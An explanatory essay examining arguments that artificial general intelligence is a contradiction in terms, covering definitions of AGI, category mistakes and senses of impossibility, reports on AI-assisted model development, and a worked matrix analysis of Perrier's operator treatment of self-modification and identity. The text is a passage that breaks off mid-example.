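# Is artificial general intelligence a contradiction in terms? Arguments that its requirements are logically incompatible, and the replies

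## What exactly is being claimed, and what would make it true?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that is competent at many kinds of task, usually measured against humans, though definitions differ. The term contrasts with narrow AI, meaning systems that each do the one job they were designed for. A chess program, for example, can't solve algebra problems. Superintelligence is a stronger notion than AGI, meaning a machine far more capable than humans in nearly every field.

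One proposed route to AGI is scaling, which means improving AI systems mainly by training similar architectures with more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) describes the strong form of this idea, which holds that the structure of general intelligence is already hidden in the statistical regularities of large and varied datasets, and that a big enough model will extract it. Many theories of advanced AI also include self-modification, in which a system changes the parts of itself that govern how it acts, learns or judges. This ranges from modest cases, such as a program that edits its own instructions, to the unbounded case, in which the system can change any part of itself, including the part that decides which edits are improvements.

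Most sceptics about AGI doubt that present methods will achieve it, or that anyone will achieve it soon. Some critics make the stronger claim that AGI is incoherent, because its definition requires properties that cannot occur together. If they are right, no amount of money or technical progress could produce it.

### The argument as a schema

Most versions of the claim fit one pattern:

1. Anything that counts as an AGI must have property A.
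2. Anything that counts as an AGI must have property B.
3. Nothing can have both A and B.
4. So AGI is impossible.
5. So research aimed at AGI is misdirected.

One example has stable identity as A and unbounded self-modification as B. Stable identity here means that the system on Friday is the same system as on Monday, not a similar replacement. An AGI seems to need this because a system can hardly pursue a goal or learn from a mistake unless it is still the system that had the goal or made the mistake. It also seems to need the ability to rewrite any part of itself, because a fixed part would limit how far it could adapt. These requirements seem to conflict, since a system that can change every part of itself can change whatever made it that system. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) gives this idea a mathematical form, but it is about superintelligence and concludes only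 that strong self-modification "may undermine" persistent identity.

The fourth line follows from the first three, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. The fifth line also requires that researchers are aiming at the thing with both A and B, and that aiming at something unreachable yields nothing worth having. The second of these assumptions is not always true. Engineers will never build a frictionless bearing, for example, but trying to build one has given them good bearings.

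Someone can also accept the fifth line and have no opinion on the fourth. In Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, a co-author of a paper against treating AGI as the field's "north-star goal" complains that the concept is ill-defined and distracts from better-defined goals. The article cites a poll by the AAAI, a professional association of AI researchers, in which 77% preferred prioritising systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over directly pursuing AGI. Someone could agree with all of this and still expect AGI to arrive.

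A long list of requirements doesn't establish a contradiction either. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that general intelligence depends on several properties, none of which reduces to any other. That could help support the first two lines of the argument, but separate requirements make a thing harder to build, not impossible, unless they are incompatible. A bicycle, for example, needs wheels and brakes, and it can have both even though neither is a form of the other.

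### Category mistakes

A different charge is that talk of machine intelligence rests on a category mistake. Gilbert Ryle (1949), in *Descartes' myth*, explained the term through a foreigner who is shown the colleges, libraries, museums and offices of Oxford or Cambridge and then asks where the University is. Someone has to explain to him that the University is the way all of these are organised, not another institution alongside them. In a similar example, a child watches the battalions, batteries and squadrons of a division march past, and then asks when the division is coming. In another, John Doe can be a friend or a stranger to Richard Roe but not to the Average Taxpayer, and as long as he thinks of the Average Taxpayer as a fellow citizen, he will picture a sort of ghost.

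Ryle's target was Descartes' picture of the mind as a second thing inside the body. He thought philosophers had assigned the facts of mental life to the wrong logical type. He accepted that mental processes occur, giving long division as an example, but objected to putting them on the same list as physical processes. A shopper would make the same mistake by claiming to have bought a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves.

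The University exists, but the visitor was wrong about what sort of thing it is. So even a successful charge of category mistake need not show that the thing in question is impossible.

Negation helps distinguish a category mistake from a simple falsehood or a contradiction. "2 + 2 = 5" is false, and its negation is true. "Some bachelor is married" is a contradiction, so it is false and its negation true however the world turns out. "The number two is blue", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, is a category mistake, and its negation, "the number two isn't blue", is just as odd. This causes trouble for a critic who calls AGI both a contradiction and a category mistake. The schema ends in a negative statement, that no machine can be an AGI, which the critic offers as true. If "this machine is generally intelligent" had the same defect as "the number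 two is blue", then "this machine is not generally intelligent" would have it too.

That dilemma depends on a disputed theory, though. Philosophers don't agree on what a category mistake is or what is wrong with one. The most popular view is that such sentences are meaningless. On rival views they have a meaning but express no proposition, or express one that is neither true nor false. The meaninglessness view has always had dissenters, including W. V. Quine, who attributed it to "a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". If category mistakes are simply false, the critic can make both charges after all. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Ofra Magidor's book *Category Mistakes* treats even Ryle's own example, the location of Oxford University, as a borderline case, because people routinely use the university's name to stand for something closely connected with it.

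Another complaint resembles both of these but is milder. According to *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a claim that some system is an AGI is "undefined" unless the speaker gives a task distribution, meaning the set of tasks the system may face and the probability of each. The claim is incomplete in the same way as "the station is ten minutes away" said without a starting point. The speaker can repair such a sentence by adding what is missing, and it is neither contradictory nor a confusion of types. The paper explicitly says that it is not arguing against progress in AI.

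### Five things "impossible" can mean

Critics use the one word for claims of very different strength:

- Self-contradictory: the description conflicts with itself. There is no largest whole number, because adding one to it would give a larger.
- Physically impossible: the description is consistent but breaks a law of nature. A perpetual motion machine is the usual example.
- Undecidable: no single algorithm answers the question correctly in every case. No program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the run will ever stop (this is the halting problem).
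- Intractable: a method exists in principle, but researchers believe that the resources it needs grow too fast with the size of the problem. Finding the shortest round trip through any given set of cities is like this.
- Out of reach of present methods: nobody now knows how to do it. Nobody knows how to build a nanomotor that could withstand the flow of blood in an artery.

Landgrebe and Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* touches on all five. They argue that the only way to an AGI is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, that this system is complex in a technical sense, and that no mathematical model can predict such systems well enough. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport (2023) asks what sort of "cannot" this is. Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. They claim that its impossibility follows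 from mathematics alone and cite the halting problem as their model. They also warn that even approximate models will drift exponentially away from reality, which Rapaport takes as a point about intractability. Yet their evidence concerns "known" or "existing" kinds of mathematics. Rapaport argues that it therefore supports only an "epistemic cannot" (no currently known methods will do it), although the book asserts a "logical cannot" (there can be no other methods).

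Rapaport is right about the passages he quotes. Turing derived a contradiction from the supposition that a universal halting-tester exists, but those passages contain no such derivation for a machine with human-level intelligence. Rapaport doesn't show that the missing mathematics will ever be found, but he doesn't need to. A gap in current knowledge is a reason for doubt, which a reader may find strong, but it isn't a proof of impossibility.

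The dispute over scaling is also about present methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) splits it into two questions: whether more computation will keep improving capabilities, and whether those capabilities will be enough for general intelligence. According to *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, scale alone only turns narrow intelligence into "broader narrow intelligence". If so, developers would need something besides scale, but this wouldn't show that the concept of AGI is contradictory.

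The five are hard to keep apart partly because proofs of impossibility all end in the same way. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such theorems, remark that they "boil down to some contradiction". One therefore has to ask which description a proof shows to be contradictory. In Turing's proof it is the description of the universal tester. Ordinary programs are unaffected, and programmers can tell that many of them stop. An undecidability theorem therefore counts against the possibility of AGI only if an AGI has to be a universal tester of some kind.

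### Why a trade-off is none of these

A trade-off holds when having more of one property means having less of another. Brcic and Yampolskiy list trade-offs as one of their five classes of impossibility theorem. In one sense they belong there, because such a theorem rules out maximizing every desirable property at once, though it leaves open having a good deal of each.

Suppose, for illustration, that engineers score systems from 0 to 1 on stability and from 0 to 1 on openness to change, and that no system's two scores can add up to more than 1.2. No system could then score 1 on both, but one could score 0.6 on both. If AGI requires 0.5 on each, the limit doesn't rule it out. If AGI requires 0.9 on each, the requirement contradicts the limit, and the third line of the schema holds for properties of that strength. So to show that AGI is contradictory, the critic has to establish the trade-off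 and also say how much of A and how much of B an AGI needs. The second step is easy to leave out.

### Four tests

Any argument of this form has to get past four questions:

1. Does the definition really require both properties?
2. Are the properties contradictory, or only in tension?
3. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
4. Would the argument also rule out human intelligence?

AGI has many competing definitions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) counts "intelligence" among W. B. Gallie's essentially contested concepts, terms that mix description with appraisal, so that competent users go on disagreeing whatever the evidence. When a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, people largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed on whether it counted. A proof that one definition is contradictory does not refute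 the others, so it matters whether anyone holds the one refuted. A writer in The Hinternet had argued that AGI is impossible, taking it to mean a system able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. He later conceded that AGI's defenders never mean this, and thought they would do better to speak of a system able in principle to *learn* any such task. Such a system could qualify without already knowing Karakalpak, a Turkic language of Central Asia.

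Whether two properties contradict each other often depends on how a small word is read, such as "can" in the running example. A ship's carpenter can replace any plank, but it doesn't follow that he replaces them all in one afternoon. Likewise, a system might be able to rewrite each of its parts and still keep enough of them at any one time to remain the same system. The critic can reply that stable identity should mean *guaranteed* identity, and that a system free to abolish its identity has no such guarantee. This restores the contradiction by strengthening A, so the critic now has to show that an AGI needs a guaranteed identity, when an unguaranteed one might serve.

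A theorem applies to the objects its author defined, which may not be the ones the reader cares about. Brcic and Yampolskiy found that certain theorems in their survey were too specific or had implicit assumptions that limit their application. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), for example, treats narrow AI as working within systems such as the algebra of the real numbers, where a procedure exists for settling every statement. On this account, a general system has to express general computable functions, so it includes the arithmetic of whole numbers and is therefore subject to undecidability. This creates a tension between being general and being certifiable. But any ordinary programming language can also express general computable functions, and nobody thinks of a programming language as generally intelligent, so the formal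 line between decidable and undecidable doesn't match the informal line between narrow and general. Undecidability also affects ordinary software, and it limits what anyone can certify about a system in general, not whether the system can exist.

The comparison with people is the quickest test, because people exist and any argument that proves them impossible has a false premise. Rapaport uses it repeatedly. Landgrebe and Smith require self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are not that reliable. They also hold that no adequate mathematical model of conversation is possible, yet people converse. Rapaport argues that people, too, act on models that leave out most of the world, and could not act otherwise. A critic can still reply by naming a relevant difference between people and computers, as Landgrebe and Smith do. They say that a computer needs a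 mathematical model to compute anything, whereas a human being is not a machine of any kind. Their argument then depends on this difference, which itself needs a proof.

The argument from identity and self-modification doesn't rule people out, because people cannot rewrite every part of themselves. But most definitions measure general intelligence against people. If people meet that standard without unbounded self-modification, a machine presumably could too, and the second line of the schema fails for AGI in the human-level sense. A critic who wants to keep that line has to argue against something more than human, such as a superintelligence whose definition includes the power to change anything about itself.

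## Do definitions of AGI, or the scaling programme, demand the properties said to conflict?

The first two lines of the schema are claims about what a machine must have to count as an AGI, so they can be checked against the definitions in use. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published an early definition, meant to cover both animals and machines, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, gave his in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014), a survey of the field. OpenAI's is in its Charter, a statement of principles that dates from 2018 according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a graded scheme in *Levels of AGI* (2023), and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues turned their definition into a scored test in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). The most recent of the six comes from Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail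 Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current models already qualify, which others dispute.

In the table, "no" means that the definition doesn't include the property, and "explicitly no" means that the authors also say general intelligence doesn't need it or can't have it.

| Definition | What counts | Stable identity | Self-modification | Unlimited generality | Perfection |
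|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments | No | No | Only for the top score | Only for the top score |
| Goertzel | Achieving varied goals in varied contexts, including ones the makers didn't anticipate | No | No | Explicitly no | No |
| OpenAI | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | No | No | No ("most") | No |
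| *Levels of AGI* | Matching a set share of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | No | Learning only | No | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | Long-term memory only | Learning only | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth of ability, judged much as we judge people | No | No | Explicitly no | Explicitly no |

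OpenAI's page *Our vision for the future of AGI* also gives a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which again sets the standard by comparison with people.

Legg and Hutter come nearest to unlimited generality, because they turned their sentence into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is an agent, meaning a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate (with a cap on the total reward each can pay out), and V is the reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with an 11-bit description has half that.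 The sum over all these environments gives every agent a score, whether it is a thermostat or a person, but there is no pass mark.

AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, has the highest possible score. It considers every program that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and takes the action with the best expected reward. No computer can run it, because the calculation never finishes, so it isn't a design for an AGI. But AIXI learns only by adding to its record of observations, and never changes the rule it uses to choose actions. So on this definition, even maximal generality doesn't require self-modification.

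None of the six definitions mentions identity over time, though two of them may need something like it. A "highly autonomous" worker has to carry a project from one day to the next. The test by Hendrycks and colleagues includes long-term memory, which a system fails if it forgets on Tuesday what it learned on Monday. This gives the critic only weak support for the first line of the schema, because work can continue when the worker changes. On a hospital ward, a patient's treatment continues when one nurse hands over to another at the end of a shift. Long tasks require the right information to be preserved, but it is a further claim that the same subject must carry it throughout.

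### Performing any task, or learning any task

Justin Smith-Ruiu, the writer in The Hinternet who withdrew his claim that AGI is impossible, had started from a stronger definition than any of these six. It required an AGI to have every human intellectual skill already. But some human skills are secret. A couple might speak a private version of English that nobody else has heard, and a healer in the mountains of Madagascar might give his potions with nobody watching. No machine could have all of these skills in advance, so no machine could meet this definition.

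No human being could be one either, since nobody speaks every couple's private language. So the argument fails the fourth test, the comparison with people, unless the critic explains why a machine should have to know all of these languages when no person does. Smith-Ruiu's revised definition avoids this problem because it requires only the ability to learn.

He also admitted that he had let the word "intellectual" drop out of his original definition halfway through the essay, which was how he came to use examples such as small boys who tease their mother by saying "bow" instead of "cow". He still thinks that most of what people do isn't problem-solving, and that definitions of AGI leave out the healer and keep the office worker filling in spreadsheets. He may well be right, but this is a complaint about which parts of human life the definitions measure. Someone who shares it can still expect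 machines to match people on the parts they do measure.

Smith-Ruiu claims to find a "subtle contradiction" in another common wording, on which an AGI can execute any intellectual task that a human being *wishes* to perform. He says that human beings don't wish to perform intellectual tasks, but wish to make a name for themselves or to prove an abusive stepfather wrong. If he is right, no tasks fall under the definition, so every machine meets it, including a pocket calculator. The wording would then be useless but not contradictory, because nothing can meet a contradictory definition.

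Defining AGI by the ability to learn does reintroduce some self-modification. A system that has learned Karakalpak has changed how it acts, but it needn't have changed how it learns or how it judges whether a guess was right. A human student of the language gains new words and habits, but she still hears, and checks her guesses against a native speaker's reaction, much as before. The critic's argument requires a system that can also rewrite how it learns and judges, and a definition based on the ability to learn doesn't require that.

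### Where self-improvement comes in

Self-improvement has a much larger role in writing about superintelligence. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and these could design better ones still, a process he called an intelligence explosion. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), put the same reasoning into numbered premises. He distinguished AI of at least human level, AI more intelligent than any human, and superintelligence, which is as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. A machine of the second kind would be better than people at building intelligent machines, so in his view superintelligence would probably follow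 unless something prevented it.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Bostrom deliberately leaves open how such an intellect would work. One form he describes does what a human mind does, only much faster, and his description does not involve rewriting anything.

Self-improvement is central to why all three writers expect superintelligence, but they define superintelligence by how well it performs. Good's machine also brings about improvement by designing *other* machines, which it could do without changing its own code.

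Perrier builds self-modification into the concept of artificial superintelligence (ASI), calling it "essential to what ASI is". The paper treats maximal generality and maximal adaptivity as part of what makes a system superintelligent. Maximal adaptivity means that the system's updates can reach every one of its components, including those it uses to tell its own features apart. Together, the two properties make a superintelligence one of the strongly self-modifying systems that Perrier's theorems are about.

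In the six definitions of AGI, "generality" refers to the range of tasks a system can handle, but in Perrier's paper it refers to the range of the system's own configurations, across its policies, its copies and its models of itself. A machine could do everything from tax law to plumbing and still have only one configuration.

Perrier argues that a superintelligence must belong to the strongly self-modifying class, but does not argue the same for AGI. The paper's introduction calls self-modification a hallmark of many theories of AGI, and the paper sometimes uses "AGI/ASI" as though the two went together. To extend the result to AGI, however, a critic needs the extra premise that an AGI must also be able to change every component of itself, which none of the six definitions includes.

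Good's reasoning suggests an argument for the extra premise. The argument is that an AGI that can do the intellectual work people do can do the work of AI engineers, who can rewrite any part of an AI system, so it could rewrite any part of itself. This doesn't follow, because being able to do a kind of work doesn't guarantee access to everything the work could be done on. A brain surgeon needn't be able to operate on her own brain, and an AGI could be an excellent engineer of other systems while its owners kept its own parameters locked.

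Journalists sometimes link the two ideas more loosely. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, people cite recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help, as a key indicator of AGI. But an indicator of AGI needn't be part of AGI itself, and even this indicator is about producing a successor.

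### How developers make and replace models

The fifth line of the schema is about what researchers are aiming at, so definitions alone don't settle the matter. A research programme might depend on unbounded self-modification even if the definition of its goal doesn't. Scaling would be the obvious candidate, because the largest companies have taken that route.

A large language model starts as a network with random parameters. Training software gives it a piece of text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and nudges the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the error. The software repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then train the model further on narrower material. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour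 more likely.

When training ends, engineers save the parameters in a file, test the model, give it a version name and copy it to many servers. In ordinary use, the server reads the parameters to produce an answer but doesn't change them, which is what people in the field mean by "frozen" weights. New information from a conversation is held in the text the model is processing, or in notes that the surrounding software keeps for later. When developers want a more capable model, they train another one, sometimes starting from an older file, release it under a new name and eventually switch the old one off.

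A single training step can change every parameter in the model, but it doesn't change the software that performs the update. The scoring rule, the training data and the network's basic layout also stay the same unless engineers decide to alter them. A critic might liken training to rewriting every part, but it revises only the model's parameters, through a procedure that people choose.

Outside records also identify which model is which. Perrier makes this point about ordinary software, which gets its persistence over time from source control, deployment systems and institutional records. A user can look up the version to check whether today's model is the same as last week's. Some experimental systems edit parts of their own machinery. Promptbreeder, for instance, rewrites the prompts it uses to generate and judge later prompts. But Perrier finds that Promptbreeder and several similar systems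 still leave something fixed, and so fall short of strong self-modification.

So if scaling did lead to an AGI, it could do so through a series of models, each fixed after training. This description doesn't help to answer whether scaling will get that far.

### Models that help to build their successors

Models now do much of the work of producing new models, which complicates this picture. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that AI systems are increasingly "being used to build the next version of themselves".

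Anthropic measures this on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The scale, described in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls the "leads" level, it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reviewed internal records, including Slack messages, and concluded that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

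The wording makes this sound closer to self-modification than it is. "Claude" is the name of a series of models, much as a car maker keeps one name for a car through many redesigns. When a Claude model writes code for training the next one, the training produces a second file of parameters and leaves the first unchanged. The company can run both at once.

In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced a similar arrangement, an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents,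 not how many researchers they could replace. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which results to pursue and whether to release a system.

Each company chose what to count in its figures and did the counting itself, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. Press accounts differ slightly on where Anthropic's index started. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% in March. Counting agents' hours can also mislead, since a later Anthropic study found that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*.

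A partial outside check came in November, after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, although human researchers were still in control and mainly used the models as research assistants. The estimate measures the pace of progress, so it doesn't confirm or update the 26%. It also relies on data and interviews that Anthropic provided. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development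 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details would help other developers speed up too. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

The most useful detail in METR's findings for the argument about identity is that three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, came from separate training runs. The runs finished one after another between July and October.

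This could all become much more automated. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. But Anthropic's index measures how much of the work of building new models AI does alone. Even if it reached 100% at AL5, a model could be doing all of that work without modifying itself.

A critic could reply that the relevant system may be the whole series of models together with the software that trains and tests them. This larger system does rewrite itself, although today it includes many people, who keep the records and decide which changes go in. If they left, the series might come to revise its own tests of what counts as an improvement, and Perrier's worry would then apply more directly. But the reply works only if the series is what has to be generally intelligent. The six definitions apply just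 as well to a single model, such as Model 3, which can meet or fail them without anyone deciding whether Model 4 is the same system.

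## Can a system that may rewrite any part of itself remain the same system?

Perrier asks what would make a system that rewrites its own tests the same system from one month to the next. The paper gives the most explicit version of the argument from identity because it states the argument in algebra.

Perrier starts from the observation that whatever modifies something must itself stay unchanged while doing so. A person can rethink her politics, for example, only by relying on a memory and a language that she isn't rewriting at the same time. Perrier calls what an update leaves unchanged a "supplement", and argues that identity over time depends on having one. A system that can rewrite any part of itself can also rewrite its supplement.

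Perrier claims only that strong self-modification "may undermine" persistent identity, and denies that this is a defect in a system. In Perrier's account, the identity of such a system is relative to whatever an observer chooses to treat as fixed, which would not make the system impossible. But Perrier also compares the system to the liar paradox, which does produce a contradiction, and a critic could use that comparison to defend the third line of the schema.

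Nobody seems to have published a reply to the paper yet, but a reader can test its main claims with matrices small enough to multiply by hand.

### The operators

Perrier represents a system by the states it could be in, and allows weighted mixtures of them. A mixture might describe several versions of an agent running side by side. An operator is a rule that turns one state or mixture into another. Three operators do most of the work:

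- The update, U, changes the system's state.
- The difference operator, D, tells states apart. It stands for the evaluators, benchmarks and other tests by which the system distinguishes its own features.
- The self-representation, R, produces the system's description of itself.

The order in which two operators act can matter. Someone who paints a house and then photographs it gets a picture of a freshly painted house. Someone who photographs the house and then paints the photograph gets something else. The commutator measures how much the order matters:

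$$[X, Y] = XY - YX$$

Here XY means "do Y first, then X". If the order makes no difference, the commutator is zero, and mathematicians say that X and Y commute.

A projector, written Π, marks whatever is supposed to give the system its identity. In the simplest case it picks out some of the states, keeps the part of a mixture that lies in them and drops the rest. Applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, so Π² = Π. The marked states might share a pattern of behaviour, a causal history or the hardware they run on. If Π commutes with the update U, then U takes marked states to marked states and unmarked states to unmarked ones, so the mark is preserved. The projector that marks every state and the one that marks none are trivial, because neither distinguishes the system from anything it might become.

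In these terms, a supplement for U is any operator that commutes with U. Every update has at least one, because the operator that changes nothing commutes with every other. A *unifying* supplement is a non-trivial projector that commutes with U, and an update can lack one that also commutes with the other operators. A system has "unconditional identity" if one non-trivial projector commutes with U, D and R. If none does, Perrier calls its identity "supplemental", meaning that an observer has to choose which operators must preserve the pattern and accept that the others will break it.

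The word "supplement" comes from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. He held that a sign gets its identity from its contrasts with other signs and from its use in ever new contexts, so its identity is never finally settled. In the algebra, D stands for the contrasts and U for the move to a new context.

### What the theorem and its corollaries prove

Theorem 1 is about self-descriptions that depend on the system's tests. Suppose that R is some combination of D with operators that commute with U, using only finitely many additions and multiplications. Then:

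$$[U, R] = \sum_j A_j\,[U, D]\,B_j$$

The operators A and B depend on how R combines its ingredients. Every term on the right contains [U, D], so if the update interferes with the tests, it normally interferes with the self-description too.

The proof uses a rule that resembles the product rule in calculus:

$$[U, YZ] = [U, Y]\,Z + Y\,[U, Z]$$

If R is D², for example, the rule gives [U, D]D + D[U, D]. Longer combinations require applying the rule repeatedly. Ingredients that commute with U contribute nothing, and each remaining term contains [U, D].

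This proof is correct, but the terms can cancel, as Perrier acknowledges. They cancel when the self-description leaves out exactly the distinctions that the update disturbs, just as a business card stays accurate after its owner's haircut because it doesn't describe hair. Perrier calls this exceptional. That is true of arbitrary algebraic combinations, but it's quite common with descriptions, because they nearly always leave things out.

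Corollary 1 says that any projector that commutes with both U and D must also commute with their commutator, C = [U, D]. This is because a projector that commutes with U and D also commutes with UD and DU, and therefore with the difference between them. Perrier presents the corollary as an additional constraint that a typical candidate will fail, but it doesn't further restrict projectors that already commute with U and D. It gives a quick way to reject candidates, but it doesn't show that every candidate fails. Perrier says that this step alone doesn't rule out unconditional identity.

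Corollary 2 compares two self-descriptions. Let s be the system's state before an update, let ρ₀ = Rs be its self-description at that point, and let ρ₁ = RUs be its self-description afterwards. Subtracting gives:

$$\rho_1 - U\rho_0 = -[U, R]\,s$$

If the commutator on the right doesn't vanish for that state, describing the updated system gives a different result from updating the old description. Perrier takes this to mean that the new description has no stable relation to the old one, and compares the problem to the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty that arises when an agent tries to prove that its successor can be trusted.

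But Uρ₀ is the result of applying the update to the old description, which is like painting a photograph of a house. There is little reason to expect the painted photograph to match a photograph of the painted house. A system that needs an accurate description after an update can make a new one. The equation also gives the exact difference between the two results, so they are related even though they are not equal.

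### Which systems are in class A?

Perrier applies these results to a class of systems called class A. A system belongs to it if it meets three conditions:

1. Each of its states breaks down into features and the tests that distinguish them.
2. Its updates may alter both the features and the tests.
3. Its self-model identifies each feature by the contrasts that the tests currently draw.

The last condition excludes the business card, as well as systems that identify their features in some other way, for instance by labels whose meaning someone outside the system has fixed. Perrier makes no claim about such systems. A critic applying the result to every superintelligence would therefore have to show that all of them need this kind of detailed self-model.

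Versions of the paper differ on how much an update must change for self-modification to count as strong. The looser definition requires only that an update may alter the tests or the self-model. The version that uses it lists Promptbreeder and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, as instances of class A. Under the stricter definition, strong self-modification disturbs every component by which the system tells its features apart, and the paper says that existing systems approach class A "without reaching it". The argument from identity is strongest under the stricter definition, because less remains on which to base the system's identity.

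### A two-state example, in which nothing survives

The smallest example that behaves as Perrier describes has two states:

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

D multiplies the first state by 1 and the second by 2, so its readings tell them apart. U swaps the two states. Multiplying in each order gives:

$$UD = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad DU = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad [U, D] = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

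The commutator isn't zero, so the update interferes with the tests. To look for a projector that commutes with both D and U, let Π have a and b in its top row and c and d in its bottom row. The bottom-left entry of DΠ is 2c, while that of ΠD is c, so Π commutes with D only if c = 0. The top-right entries force b = 0 in the same way. Since Π² = Π, a and d must each be 0 or 1, and Π commutes with U only if a = d. That leaves only the two trivial projectors, the one that marks both states and the one that marks neither.

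So this system has supplemental identity but no unconditional identity. The projector onto the first state alone commutes with the tests, D, but not with the update, U. The projector that replaces each of a mixture's two weights with their average commutes with U but not with D. An observer can use either projector, but no non-trivial projector commutes with both D and U.

Corollary 2 is easy to check here too. If R = D and the system starts in the first state, written (1, 0), its self-description is (1, 0), and updating that description gives (0, 1). Updating the system first and then describing it gives (0, 2). The results differ by (0, 1), which matches the formula.

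However, these matrices could also describe a lamp. Let the first state be "off" and the second "on". D is then a light meter that reads 1 in the dark and 2 in the light, and U is a press of the switch. No non-trivial projector survives pressing the switch, but it's still the same lamp. Projectors mark states that a thing can be in, and a thing can change state without becoming a different thing. Losing a projector means losing identity only if the projector marked something essential.

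The lamp example also shows a gap between the algebra and its interpretation. Perrier uses a non-zero [U, D] to represent an update that acts on the system's tests. But pressing the switch doesn't change the light meter, and D is the same matrix before and after. The commutator is non-zero because the update changes the meter's reading. It would also be non-zero if someone had tampered with the meter, so a non-zero commutator doesn't show whether a system rewrites its tests or merely changes what they measure.

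### A four-state example, in which something survives

With four states, a system can be in class A on either definition and still have an unconditional identity. Imagine a program that could run either a library or a warehouse, with two ways of filing for each:

| State | What the program runs | How it files things | Reading of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A library | By author | 1 |
| 2 | A library | By title | 2 |
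| 3 | A warehouse | By size | 3 |
| 4 | A warehouse | By weight | 4 |

D is the matrix with 1, 2, 3 and 4 down its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let R = D, so the program's self-description records every distinction that its tests draw. The update changes the filing method, swapping state 1 with state 2 and state 3 with state 4:

$$U = \begin{pmatrix} 0&1&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&1\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Pi = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0\\ 0&0&0&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

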